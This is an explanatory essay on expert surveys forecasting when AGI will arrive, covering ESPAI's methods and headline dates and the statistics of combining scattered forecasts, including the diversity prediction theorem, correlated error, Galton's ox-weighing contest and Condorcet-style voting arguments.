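# Expert surveys on when AGI will arrive, and what the combined answers show when single answers are unreliable

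## What the surveys ask and what the answers look like

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. No measurement can tell us when it will arrive, so for half a century researchers have asked people who work on AI. In a timeline survey, the organisers ask many AI researchers the same questions about a milestone such as AGI, and each researcher answers with dates or probabilities. The organisers then combine the answers into an aggregate, such as a single date or a curve of probabilities over the years.

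The answers vary widely. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, ran the third round of its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). It asked some respondents how many years would pass before there was an even chance that machines could do every human occupation. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the raw answers. About 15% of these respondents wrote 20 years or less, and about 15% wrote 200 years or more. But the headline in VentureBeat, a technology news site, gave a single figure for the survey, a 50% chance that AI beats humans at all tasks in 20 years.

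In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), which covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues accept that such disagreement limits how many respondents can be close to the truth. They add that the average of many noisy guesses has been fairly accurate in other fields, but leave open how far that holds for AI.

Such polls go back at least to 1972, when the British computer scientist Donald Michie asked colleagues about machines with human-level intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Half a dozen more surveys followed before 2020.

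*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists ESPAI among the major surveys, along with a newer panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute also asks about nearer, more measurable milestones. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when an AI model will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2037 among the public, and 2028 among superforecasters (people with top records in past forecasting tournaments). Anyone can check those answers within a few years, but ESPAI's main questions are about something much further off and harder to define.

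### The two milestones in ESPAI

AI Impacts has never used the word AGI for its main milestone. It asks about two events and defines each of them.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when machines without human help "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second milestone, full automation of labor (FAOL), is reached "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that machines on their own could do each occupation better and at lower cost than people. For both milestones, respondents are told to ignore work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, not what firms have adopted.

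This is a high bar, because "every task" includes physical work as well as desk work, and the machine has to be cheaper as well as better. Other pollsters set a lower one. Cybernews, a news outlet, polled 103 researchers in October 2026 and defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article on the poll, 22.3% of them thought that AGI already existed and 3.9% that nobody could ever build it. The sample is small, and its dates aren't directly comparable with ESPAI's because the two polls asked about different events.

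Respondents put HLMI and FAOL many decades apart, although the two look like nearly the same event, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect the gap is at least partly a framing effect, meaning a difference in answers caused by a question's wording or format rather than by what it asks.

### From invitation to answer

For the 2023 round of ESPAI, AI Impacts identified about 21,800 people who had published in the previous year at any of six leading venues (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR). It emailed the 20,066 whose addresses it found. The 2022 round invited only a random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML. "Expert" in this survey means a recent author at a top venue, which includes doctoral students with one accepted paper as well as heads of laboratories.

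The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50 for a questionnaire that took about 15 minutes. In 2023, 2,778 people replied, roughly one in seven of those who received the emails.

Each respondent sees only part of the questionnaire. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), the software assigns questions at random, and most go to between 5% and 50% of respondents. In 2023, the HLMI question drew 1,714 usable answers and the FAOL question 774. Because the assignment is random, the group that gets each question is a fair sample of everyone who took part, but not necessarily of everyone who was invited.

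Respondents answer more preliminary questions before the FAOL question than before the HLMI question. They first estimate when machines could take over four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated, and finally estimate when machines could take over all occupations. Each respondent is also asked about four of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a best-selling novel, which yields about 250 estimates per task.

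Respondents are also randomly assigned one of two answer formats, which they use throughout the survey. Half get the fixed-probabilities framing and state in how many years the milestone will have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half get the fixed-years framing and state how probable the milestone is within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI, the last period is 40 years because of a mistake in an early round, which AI Impacts has kept so that the rounds stay comparable.

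Either way, a respondent gives three pairs, each a year and a probability. In 2023, the median answers to the HLMI question with fixed probabilities were 5, 20 and 50 years, meaning a 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2043 and 90% by 2073. With fixed years, the medians were 10%, 30% and 50% for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. The fixed-years answers put HLMI clearly later, which is another framing effect. Each respondent's three pairs are points on a cumulative probability curve, which gives the probability that the event has happened by each year. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each respondent's points and averages the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average passes 50%.

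### The headline dates

| ESPAI round | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Year with a 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates for the first three rounds come from a paper by Grace and colleagues. Two of them vary slightly. The paper gives the 2016 FAOL date as 2136 in its text and 2138 in a table, and some accounts give the 2022 HLMI date as 2059. The second difference is probably due to rounding, since the paper also puts that forecast at 37 years from 2022.

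The figures for the latest round come from Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site that described the results in October 2026. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It had invited researchers at 19,874 addresses, and 1,580 respondents remained in the analysis after it removed people it had invited by mistake. They answered before any of the AI progress of 2025 and 2026, so even the newest ESPAI dates reflect old opinions.

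The HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months before the 2023 round, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, and five years earlier in the round after that. Measured from the year of each survey, the wait for HLMI shrank from 45 years to 18. The FAOL date first moved 28 years later, then 48 years earlier, then another 18 years earlier. The two dates are at least 56 years apart in every round, which is more than either has moved from one round to the next. Knowing which question a reported date answers is therefore more informative than knowing the year of the survey.

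Adamczewski looked at how others had reported the survey and found that they had repeated the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date. The HLMI date, 2047, is the year in which the averaged curve crosses 50%, but people tend to misname it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls it a "median estimate", which sounds as if half the respondents had named an earlier year and half a later one. Among respondents who named a year themselves, the median was 20 years from 2023, or 2043. The gap is larger for FAOL, where the median was 2093 and the averaged curve crosses 50% in 2116.

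### How far apart the answers lie

AI Impacts noted in its summary of the 2023 round that individuals "disagreed a lot". To measure the disagreement, Adamczewski pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers, drew a curve through each respondent's three points and read off the probability of full automation by 2048, 25 years after the survey. For a quarter of respondents, that probability was below 1%, and for another quarter it was above 60%.

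Nobody answered a question about 2048, so these figures depend on curves that Adamczewski drew between the points people gave. Some of the disagreement also comes from pooling two questions that people answer differently. But answers still varied widely among respondents who were all asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years, with the same wording and format. Their median was 30%, but about 15% of them said 4% or less, and about 15% said 75% or more.

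The spread is how far the respondents' answers lie from one another. It is easy to confuse with the uncertainty that each respondent states. Suppose ten people all give a 50% chance of HLMI by 2050. Each is very unsure, but the spread is zero. If five of them instead say 0% and five say 100%, each is certain and the spread is as large as it can be. The average is 50% in both cases, so you can't tell from the average alone which case produced it.

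The spread of answers also differs from the margin of error around the aggregate. On the published graphs, the band around the curve is narrower for 2023 than for 2022. Grace and colleagues warn that this band shows how precisely the survey estimates the average opinion, and that it narrowed because more people took part, not because respondents' forecasts had converged.

The researchers may underestimate how much they disagree with each other. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

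### A date, a curve or a record of opinion

People go to these surveys for different things, and the same set of answers can serve one purpose well and another badly.

Many people want a best-guess date. ESPAI's candidate from the 2023 round is 2047, the year by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. That date alone doesn't show how much earlier or later the event might come, and Adamczewski advises against reporting it on its own. For his pooled version of the two milestones, he would instead report a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

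The combined answers form a probability curve, which is usually what a decision-maker needs. The 2023 curve for HLMI reaches 10% in 2027, 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110, so going from 20% to 50% takes 16 years and going from 50% to 80% takes 63. A government drafting safety rules has reason to care about the early end of the curve. The 10% date was 2025 in the 2016 round, 2029 in the 2022 round and 2027 in the 2023 round. Between 2016 and 2023, it moved two years later even though the 50% date moved earlier.

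A curve is also harder to mark right or wrong. If HLMI arrived in 2035, that wouldn't show that the 2023 curve was right, because many other curves would also have given it a fair chance by then. Forecasts like these are usually tested for calibration, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, but the test requires many events.

Readers can also treat the survey simply as a report of what experts believe. In that case it is accurate if it matches the views of the researchers it claims to describe, even if all of them are wrong about when HLMI will arrive. A skewed set of respondents or a question that people misread can make it inaccurate. AI Impacts defends the survey partly on this ground. People had often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and answers from thousands of researchers could refute that claim without being good forecasts.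 Similarly, the claim that no serious researcher expects HLMI within 20 years is false regardless of when HLMI arrives.

The spread in the answers is a nuisance to someone who wants a date and would like to average it out, but in a report of expert opinion it is one of the main findings. "AI researchers expect HLMI in 2047" is a poor summary because it describes so few of them. Grace and colleagues write that experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth", and the AI Impacts FAQ recommends treating them as rough estimates that give reason to study the matter more closely, not as exact numbers to act on.

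## Why scattered answers can still have an accurate average

Katja Grace, who has led every round of ESPAI, thinks the wide disagreement is evidence against the individual answers but not against the combined one. In the AI Impacts FAQ she writes that predictions vary so much that experts "must each be fairly inaccurate on average", but that this "says nothing about whether as a group their aggregate judgments are good". AI Impacts had made the same argument before its first survey, in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), which treats the century-wide range of published predictions as strong evidence that many are wrong, "though not that the aggregate distribution is uninformative". A short algebraic argument supports both parts of the claim.

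### The diversity prediction theorem

Suppose each respondent names a single year. Call the average of the answers m and the true year T. A respondent who answers x is wrong by x − T. That error has two parts, the distance from the answer to the average and the distance from the average to the truth:

x − T = (x − m) + (m − T)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (x − m)² + (m − T)² + 2(x − m)(m − T). Now average this over all respondents. The last term vanishes, because answers above the average balance answers below it and the differences x − m add up to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

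squared error of the average = average squared individual error − variance of the answers

Scott Page of the University of Michigan reports what he calls the diversity prediction theorem in his slides *Leveraging Diversity* as "Crowd Error = Average Error - Diversity". Diversity here is the variance, a measure of spread equal to the average squared distance of the answers from their own mean. Statisticians have long used the same identity under the name bias-variance decomposition.

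If five researchers answer 2030, 2040, 2050, 2070 and 2110, their average answer is 2060 and the variance is 800. The table shows the calculation for two possible true arrival dates.

| | If the truth is 2055 | If the truth is 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of the five answers, in years | 25, 15, 5, 15, 55 | 5, 5, 15, 35, 75 |
| Average squared individual error | 825 | 1,425 |
| Variance of the answers | 800 | 800 |
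| Squared error of the average | 25 | 625 |
| Error of the average | 5 years | 25 years |

The typical individual error, measured as the root-mean-square (the square root of the average squared error), is about 29 years in the first case and 38 in the second. It can't be less than 28 years, the square root of 800, whatever the true year is, because the squared error of the average can't be negative. So even long before the event, we can tell from the answers alone that the people who gave them are typically off by at least 28 years. But we can't tell whether the average of their answers is off by 5 years, as in the first case, or by 25, as in the second.

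ESPAI's answers allow a similar calculation. Suppose full automation takes 110 years. In 2023, about 15% of those who named a year for it said 20 years or less, and another 15% said 200 or more. Even if everyone else were exactly right, these two groups would bring the root-mean-square error to about 49 years. That figure measures how far the respondents' middle dates miss. Each respondent was naming the year by which they saw an even chance of full automation, and that judgment can be reasonable even if automation comes later.

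The identity also holds for probabilities, which ESPAI averages instead of dates. The true value is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Imagine three respondents who give HLMI a 4%, a 30% and a 75% chance within 20 years, roughly the spread in the 2023 round. Their average is about 36%. If HLMI arrives in time, the mean squared error of the three answers is 0.491, and the squared error of their average is 0.405. If it doesn't, the figures are 0.218 and 0.132. In both cases the average has the lower error, by 0.086, which is the variance of the three answers.

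### How much averaging gains

Whenever people give different answers, the squared error of their average answer is smaller than the average of their individual squared errors. This guarantee is weak because most of the individuals can still be closer to the truth than the average is. If the truth is 2035, three of the five researchers in the example do better than the average of 2060. The average still has a smaller squared error than the five researchers have on average, but only because the answer of 2110 is so far off. *Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020) describes a real case in which the average did worse than about 85% of the individuals.

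One study used data from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists have predicted quantities such as output and unemployment every quarter since 1968. The average forecast was more accurate than every individual forecast in fewer than 2% of cases, and more accurate than most of them in fewer than 70%. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (Siqueira Neto and Fontanari, 2022) extended this work to 15,455 forecasting rounds with about 35 economists in each. The combined forecast missed by about 20% on average, compared with 22% for a forecaster picked at random, 15% for the best forecaster in each round, and 31% for a standard statistical extrapolation.

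Combining the economists' forecasts was much better than extrapolating past data, but only slightly better than picking one economist at random. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari suspect that the wisdom of crowds is famous because people selectively retell its successes. They cite three guessing experiments in which the average guess was off by 1.8% for the length of a paper strip, 16.5% for the number of sweets in a jar and 28.4% for the number of pages in a book.

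The average's gain over a randomly chosen respondent should be much larger in ESPAI, because the gain in squared error equals the variance of the answers, and AI researchers disagree widely. But the larger gain mostly reflects how inaccurate a single respondent is likely to be.

Both papers point out that the minus sign in the theorem doesn't mean a more varied group has a more accurate average, because the spread and the individual errors don't change independently. If the answer of 2110 in the example were 2210, the variance would rise from 800 to 4,400 and the average would move to 2080. If the truth is 2055, the average would then be off by 25 years instead of 5. In Reia and Fontanari's study of nominal GDP forecasts, a wider spread tended to go with a larger error of the average. The later paper, citing this work, describes the link between spread and error as not meaningful. On either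 reading, a wide spread doesn't indicate a good average. Forecasts for a year ahead were also about four times as scattered as forecasts for the current quarter and a third as accurate, and ESPAI's main questions concern events decades away.

The guarantee also depends on the measure of error. The blog post *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains that the average beats a randomly picked answer, in expectation, under any strictly convex measure. Roughly, this means that each additional year of error adds a larger penalty than the last. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, gives a counterexample with the opposite kind of measure, the square root of the error. Under that measure, if everyone errs on the same side, the average does worse than a randomly picked answer does in expectation.

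If the truth is 2120, all five answers are too early, by 90, 80, 70, 50 and 10 years. The square roots of those errors average 7.4. The average answer is 60 years too early, and the square root of 60 is 7.7, so by this measure picking one of the five at random does better, on average, than using the average answer. The measure is plausible because, for someone planning a career or a law, a forecast that misses by 80 years is barely worse than one that misses by 60.

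### Individual error and shared error

The identity is true of any set of numbers, so it can't explain why an average would come close to the truth. For that we need an assumption about where the errors come from. A simple model splits each answer into three parts:

answer = truth + shared error + individual error

Everyone in the survey shares some error, which might come from a misleading trend they have all read about or from the wording of the question. The rest of each person's error is independent of everyone else's. Averaging many answers largely cancels individual errors in opposite directions, but it doesn't reduce the shared error.

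Let σ (sigma) be the standard deviation of one respondent's total error and ρ (rho) the correlation between the errors of any two respondents. In this model ρ is also the fraction of the error variance that is shared. The shared part therefore has variance ρσ² and the individual part (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging n unrelated errors divides their variance by n, so the variance of the average is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

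Its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the average and the truth. The table gives the standard error in years for respondents whose individual errors have a standard deviation of 30 years.

| Respondents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 13.1 | 18.2 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 9.9 | 16.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 9.5 | 16.5 |

With 1,000 respondents, the standard error is about 1 year if their errors are unrelated and about 16 years if the correlation ρ is 0.3. Almost all the reduction in standard error in the last column comes from the first ten respondents. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the average of 1,000 respondents is no more accurate than the average of ten independent ones.

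Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, describe a set of dependent sources as giving as much information as some smaller number of independent sources. In the model here, that number is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). At ρ = 0.3, a thousand researchers give about as much information as 3.3 independent ones. The correction goes back to the statistician Leslie Kish, according to *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026).

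A group may also have a constant lean, for example if AI researchers as a profession always expect things too early. Page's more general formula adds the square of this bias to the other terms. A lean of 20 years adds 400 to the expected squared error, however many people answer. Forecasts of many events could help distinguish a constant lean from a shared error that varies from case to case. For a single event such as the arrival of HLMI, the two look the same because either one moves all the answers in the same direction.

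Shared error also doesn't affect the spread of the answers. If all five answers in the example were 20 years later, the variance would still be 800. A margin of error calculated from the spread, like the band around ESPAI's curve, therefore covers the second term of the formula but not the first. The HLMI question got well over a thousand answers in 2023, so the second term is tiny and nearly all the error in the headline date must be shared.

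The survey gives one indirect sign of shared error. Its HLMI date moved 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, though the true date didn't move. If both dates are read as best guesses, at least one was off by more than six years. If respondents had made only individual errors of around 30 years, averaging hundreds of answers per round would have kept each average within a few years of the truth, and a 13-year gap would be very unlikely. Respondents may well have had good reason to change their minds in 2023, but when the same news moves everyone at once, any error they had before it was a shared one.

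Measuring ρ directly would require a record of many forecasts with known outcomes. Researchers have more often measured how closely experts' judgments agree. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, and concludes that in many cases consulting more experts adds almost nothing. These correlations can't be used as values of ρ, because ρ concerns only experts' errors, and two excellent judges can agree closely because both are right.

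Recruiting from groups with different shared errors improves the average more than recruiting more people from the same group. Suppose half of the 1,000 respondents come from one community and half from another, ρ is 0.3 within each community, and the two communities' shared errors are unrelated. The standard error is then just under 12 years, compared with about 16 if all the respondents came from one community. Adding a million more people from that one community would still leave it at about 16.

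People who see one another's predictions can become less diverse in their views and less accurate on average, according to research reviewed in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026). *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites a study in which social influence made estimates converge without making them more accurate. If AI researchers' timelines converged over the next few survey rounds, it would therefore be hard to tell whether the researchers had learned something or had only influenced one another.

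### The ox at Plymouth

The standard example of an accurate average comes from a cattle show in Plymouth. Visitors paid sixpence to guess on a card what a live ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the best guesses won prizes. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, analysed the 787 legible cards. He reported a middle guess of 1,207 pounds and a true weight of 1,198 pounds, an error of 0.8%. He thought the result "more creditable to the trustworthiness of a democratic judgment than might have been expected".

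Both figures were slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went through the original worksheets and found that the ox weighed 1,197 pounds and the median guess was 1,208, an error of 11 pounds, or about 1%. The mean guess was 1,197 pounds, the same as the ox's weight.

Because the mean was exactly right, the identity implies that the typical individual error equalled the spread of the guesses. Karl Pearson later calculated their standard deviation as 61.9 pounds, about 5% of the animal's weight. (Page's figures for the same example imply about 54 pounds.) Even if the guesses had been independent and centred on the truth, the mean of all 787 would typically have missed by about 2 pounds, so the exact match was partly luck.

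The crowd also knew about cattle. In *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, a letter to *Nature*, Perry-Coste (1907) objected that most entrants to such contests were butchers, farmers and others who judged cattle for a living. He said they competed often, compared notes afterwards and used the experience to correct their next guesses. He knew of a butcher's son under thirteen who was already among the best judges in his district. In a published reply, *The Ballot-Box*, Galton argued that 800 entrants were too many to be mostly experts and that some guesses were too wild for experts, but he admitted that he had no facts to test this and proposed that entrants state their occupation on future cards.

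Each entrant at Plymouth could look at the ox, and two people who misjudged its weight had often misjudged different things, which kept their errors independent. Experts in timeline surveys can't observe HLMI, so they have to infer its date from much the same published results. When those results are misleading, they mislead many experts at once.

The entrants also knew roughly what an ox weighs. Reia and Fontanari describe a psychological model in which people start from that typical weight and adjust it for cues such as the animal's height or how far its ribs show. The guesses stayed within a fairly narrow range, with 90% between 1,074 and 1,293 pounds, a ratio of 1.2 between top and bottom. A technology that has never arrived has no typical arrival date to start from, and the middle 70% of ESPAI's answers about full automation span a ratio of about ten.

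A butcher also learns the weight of every animal he cuts up, so he can check his guesses, but no AI researcher has ever checked a forecast of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) against its arrival. Grace and colleagues write that there are no established methods for making such judgments well.

### Conditions for a useful average

Scattered answers can have an accurate average only if they contain some real information about the date. If 1,000 people drew years at random between 2030 and 2230, their average would fall within about four years of 2130 nearly every time. It would look precise but contain no information about when AGI will arrive. As Siqueira Neto and Fontanari put it, nothing good can come from aggregating random information. A stable aggregate therefore doesn't show that the respondents are informed. ESPAI's HLMI date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, which would be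 equally likely if the group knew something or was repeating a habit. Grace and colleagues argue that researchers do have something to contribute, because they know the technology and have watched it progress.

The errors must also be at least partly independent. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) prove two theorems about groups that use the median answer. In the first, the members' judgements are independent given the truth, and each member has less than an even chance of guessing too low and less than an even chance of guessing too high, so the guesses centre on the truth. As such a group grows, the probability that its median is exactly right rises towards certainty.

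Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic, because people talk to each other and rely on the same evidence. Their second theorem allows for common causes that sometimes mislead everybody. It requires only that situations that help people judge correctly be more likely than situations that mislead them to the same degree. Larger groups are then still more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability generally levels off below certainty, because the situation may be misleading. At best, this second result applies to a survey of AI researchers.

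Finally, the group must not share a large bias, because averaging independent answers doesn't remove it. If 1,000 researchers made unrelated individual errors but also shared a bias of 20 years toward early dates, their average would still be 20 years early, give or take a year. A bias of that size is plausible. In 2015, AI Impacts guessed that selecting a group for optimism about AI makes its median date about two decades earlier.

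A known bias would do little harm, because one could subtract it. Dietrich and List point out that a group known to guess low could use an answer above the median. At a cattle show, the organisers could work out the correction from last year's guesses. HLMI has no such record, so any correction has to come from forecasts of other things or from an argument about why researchers would be biased in one direction.

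## When most answers must be wrong, what that says about the rest

Suppose we ask 100 AI researchers when AGI will arrive, and 25 choose each of four periods: before 2035, 2035 to 2050, 2050 to 2100, and after 2100. AGI can arrive in only one of those periods, so at least 75 of the researchers are wrong. A sceptic can therefore raise a serious objection to expert surveys. The 25 who are right had the same training as the other 75, read the same papers and reasoned in the same way. If that reasoning gives a wrong answer three times out of four, those 25 may just have been lucky. Even if a few of them did know something, nobody can identify them in advance. The sceptic concludes that the whole set of answers is useless.

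The closest published version of this argument is in Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). They write that we listen to experts because skill and experience are supposed to give them insight. If other experts with the same background reach the opposite conclusion, the insight can't have come from the background, and we should discount it. We can dismiss a fringe view as a mistake, but when many experts hold each position, Armstrong and Sotala think that outsiders usually "can't tell which position is true".

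Researchers' answers about when AGI will arrive may still be useful as a set, even though most of them must be wrong. The researchers are probably alike, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines, and that differing definitions explain only part of this. Because most of the answers must be wrong, there is good reason not to rely on one researcher picked at random.

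### Three crowds with 25 right answers

Imagine three crowds of 100 people who answer independently. In each crowd, we expect exactly 25 people to be right.

In one crowd, people choose among four ranges of dates, and each person has a 25% chance of picking any given range, whichever one is true. The counts will differ a little by chance, and the most popular range will be the true one a quarter of the time. The same counts would be equally likely whichever range was true, so we learn nothing from them about the date, and the sceptic is right about this crowd.

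Another crowd chooses among ten ranges. The true range gets 25% of the answers, and the other nine split the rest evenly, at about 8.3% each. Most people are still wrong, but we now expect the true range to get about three times as many answers as any other.

To see how often the true range comes first, compare it with one of the wrong ranges. Let n be the number of people, p the probability that a person picks the true range and q the probability that they pick that particular wrong one. The lead of the true range over the wrong one has

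mean = n(p − q) = 100 × (0.25 − 0.083) = 16.7

variance = n[p + q − (p − q)²] = 30.6

The standard deviation is therefore about 5.5. With 100 people, the lead roughly follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The true range fails to beat the wrong one if the lead is zero or negative. Because the lead is a whole number, the usual correction puts the cut-off at 0.5, which is about 2.9 standard deviations below the mean. The probability of a lead below that cut-off is about 0.0017. With nine wrong ranges, the chance that any of them ties with or beats the true range is at most nine times that, or 1.6%, so the most popular range is the true one about 98% of the time.

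A crowd like this could consist of 17 people who know the answer and 83 who guess blindly. About eight guesses land in each of the ten ranges, so the true range gets about 25 answers in total. About a third of those are luck, as the sceptic suspected, and we can't tell which. We can still identify the true range, because the guesses are spread evenly over all ten ranges and the informed answers all fall in one.

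In the last crowd, there are four ranges again and the true one still attracts 25% of answers, but a wrong one attracts 45%, perhaps because an impressive demonstration has misled many people in the same way. The other two attract 15% each. With 100 people, the popular wrong range is expected to lead the true one by 20 answers, with a standard deviation of about 8, so it leads about 99% of the time. Asking more people makes this worse. By the same approximation, the true range gets more answers than the popular wrong one about 9% of the time with 25 people, 0.6% with 100, and less than once in a million times with 400.

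So the number of wrong answers doesn't determine whether the crowd is useful. What matters is whether the wrong answers are scattered or concentrated.

### From two options to many

The mathematics goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 considered a vote between two options. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) explains that his jury theorem assumes each voter independently has the same probability, above one half, of being right. As the number of voters grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right. With only two options, all the wrong votes go to the same option, so when most voters are wrong, the wrong option wins.

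With more than two options, the true one can win without a majority. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic democracy*, extended Condorcet's theorem to plurality voting, in which the option with the most votes wins. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) gives the probability that the true option wins as the number of independent voters grows. It tends to 1 if voters are more likely to choose the true option than any other, to 0 if they are more likely to choose some wrong option, and to 1/r if r options, including the true one, tie for most likely. The three crowds are examples of these results.

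In practice, this offers limited comfort, partly because of the number of options. Chierichetti (2011), in *Voting with Limited Information and Many Alternatives*, considers voters who each have only noisy private information about which option is best. Plurality voting can find the best option, but the number of voters needed to guarantee this grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of options. Other things equal, dividing the future into twice as many date ranges multiplies that minimum by eight.

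Shared error also makes the most common answer less reliable. Suppose the 100 people choosing among ten ranges are really ten groups of ten, and everyone in a group copies the same person. Each of those ten people still has a 25% chance of being right, but the true range gets more answers than any other only about 40% of the time, compared with 98% when all 100 people answer independently.

We also can't tell from the counts alone whether the most popular answer is right or just a common mistake. The political theorist Robert Goodin makes this point about votes between two options. If a large electorate splits 60 to 40, its members are right on average either 60% or 40% of the time, and "we still have to decide which". For a survey of AI researchers, we would need a separate reason to think that more of them chose the true date than any single wrong one.

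*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first ESPAI round, gives a reason to think experts may be able to predict AI progress. Individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been remarkably regular, as has progress on some AI tasks, and experts could use that regularity in their predictions. Armstrong and Sotala would reply that trends help only if AGI will come from hard work and money, which they call "grind". If it takes a new idea, extrapolating a trend won't tell us when someone will have it. They found that people who predict AI from the growth of computing power often don't show that no new idea is needed. Whether trends can predict AGI matters more to a survey's value than the share of respondents who turn out to be wrong.

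Dates also differ from the options on a ballot because a wrong date can still be close to the right one. The mean guess at Plymouth exactly matched the ox's weight, but if the guesses roughly followed a bell curve, about 94% of them were off by more than five pounds. The share of wrong answers depends on how narrow the ranges are, and with single-year ranges nearly everyone would be wrong. People drawing lots could produce an even split over four ranges of dates, but so could people who make large errors around the true date.

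### When errors should lower trust in a group

The sceptic is right that one person's mistake can be evidence against another. Suppose you believed that each AI researcher had a 70% chance of picking the right range out of four. You then ask 20 of them, and five choose each range, so at most five are right. If your belief were correct and their errors independent, the chance of so few right answers would be about 1 in 23,000. You should give up the belief and trust the next researcher less, even before hearing their answer.

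How much less you should trust the researchers on learning that most of them are wrong depends on how accurate you expected them to be. Someone who already thought each researcher had a 25% chance of being right should lose no confidence on learning that three-quarters are wrong. It also depends on how often a random guess would be right. A researcher who is right 25% of the time does no better than someone guessing among four date ranges, but is right two and a half times as often as someone guessing among ten.

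Even when most answers are wrong, agreement among some of them can be evidence of the right one. Imagine 100 thermometers from one factory, all in the same room. If 25 read 21 degrees and the other 75 give readings all over the scale, most of them are broken, and one picked at random is probably wrong. But you can be fairly sure that the room is at 21 degrees, because broken thermometers rarely agree by accident. If 45 of the others all read 26 degrees, however, you would have to consider whether those 45 came from a faulty batch.

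Some experts' errors also needn't discredit others who work differently. Armstrong and Sotala list signs that an expert deserves more trust, including a good track record, clear predictions that others can check, and closer contact with empirical evidence. They doubt that such signs can usually settle a strong disagreement. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh later analysed five well-known cases one at a time, including the predictions made for the 1956 Dartmouth conference and those of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Survey answers are harder to analyse this way because most of what we have from each respondent is a few numbers.

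### What counts as wrong when the answer is a probability

So far, everyone has bet on a single range, but ESPAI respondents give probabilities that HLMI will arrive by different years. Someone who gives a 50% chance by 2060 isn't refuted if it arrives in 2045, because that 50% covers every year up to 2060. How surprised they should be depends on the rest of their answer. If they gave only a 10% chance by 2050, then 2045 is much earlier than they expected, but if they gave 40% by 2045, it is unremarkable.

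Take two respondents to the 2023 survey. One gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The other gives the same chances for 10, 40 and 100 years. Their 50% dates, 2043 and 2063, are 20 years apart. But the first gives an 80% chance of HLMI arriving between 2028 and 2073, and the second gives the same chance for 2033 to 2123. Any date from 2033 to 2073 falls within both ranges, so the argument about mutually exclusive ranges applies in full only to people who are certain.

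Experts may also be predicting different events. AI Impacts compared how two researchers, Pei Wang and Nils Nilsson, interpreted questions about human-level AI. Wang took it to mean a system that processes information on the same principles as people do, while Nilsson took it to mean one that can do about 80% of human jobs. They could give dates decades apart and both be right. ESPAI reduces this problem by defining its milestones, though respondents can still interpret the definitions differently.

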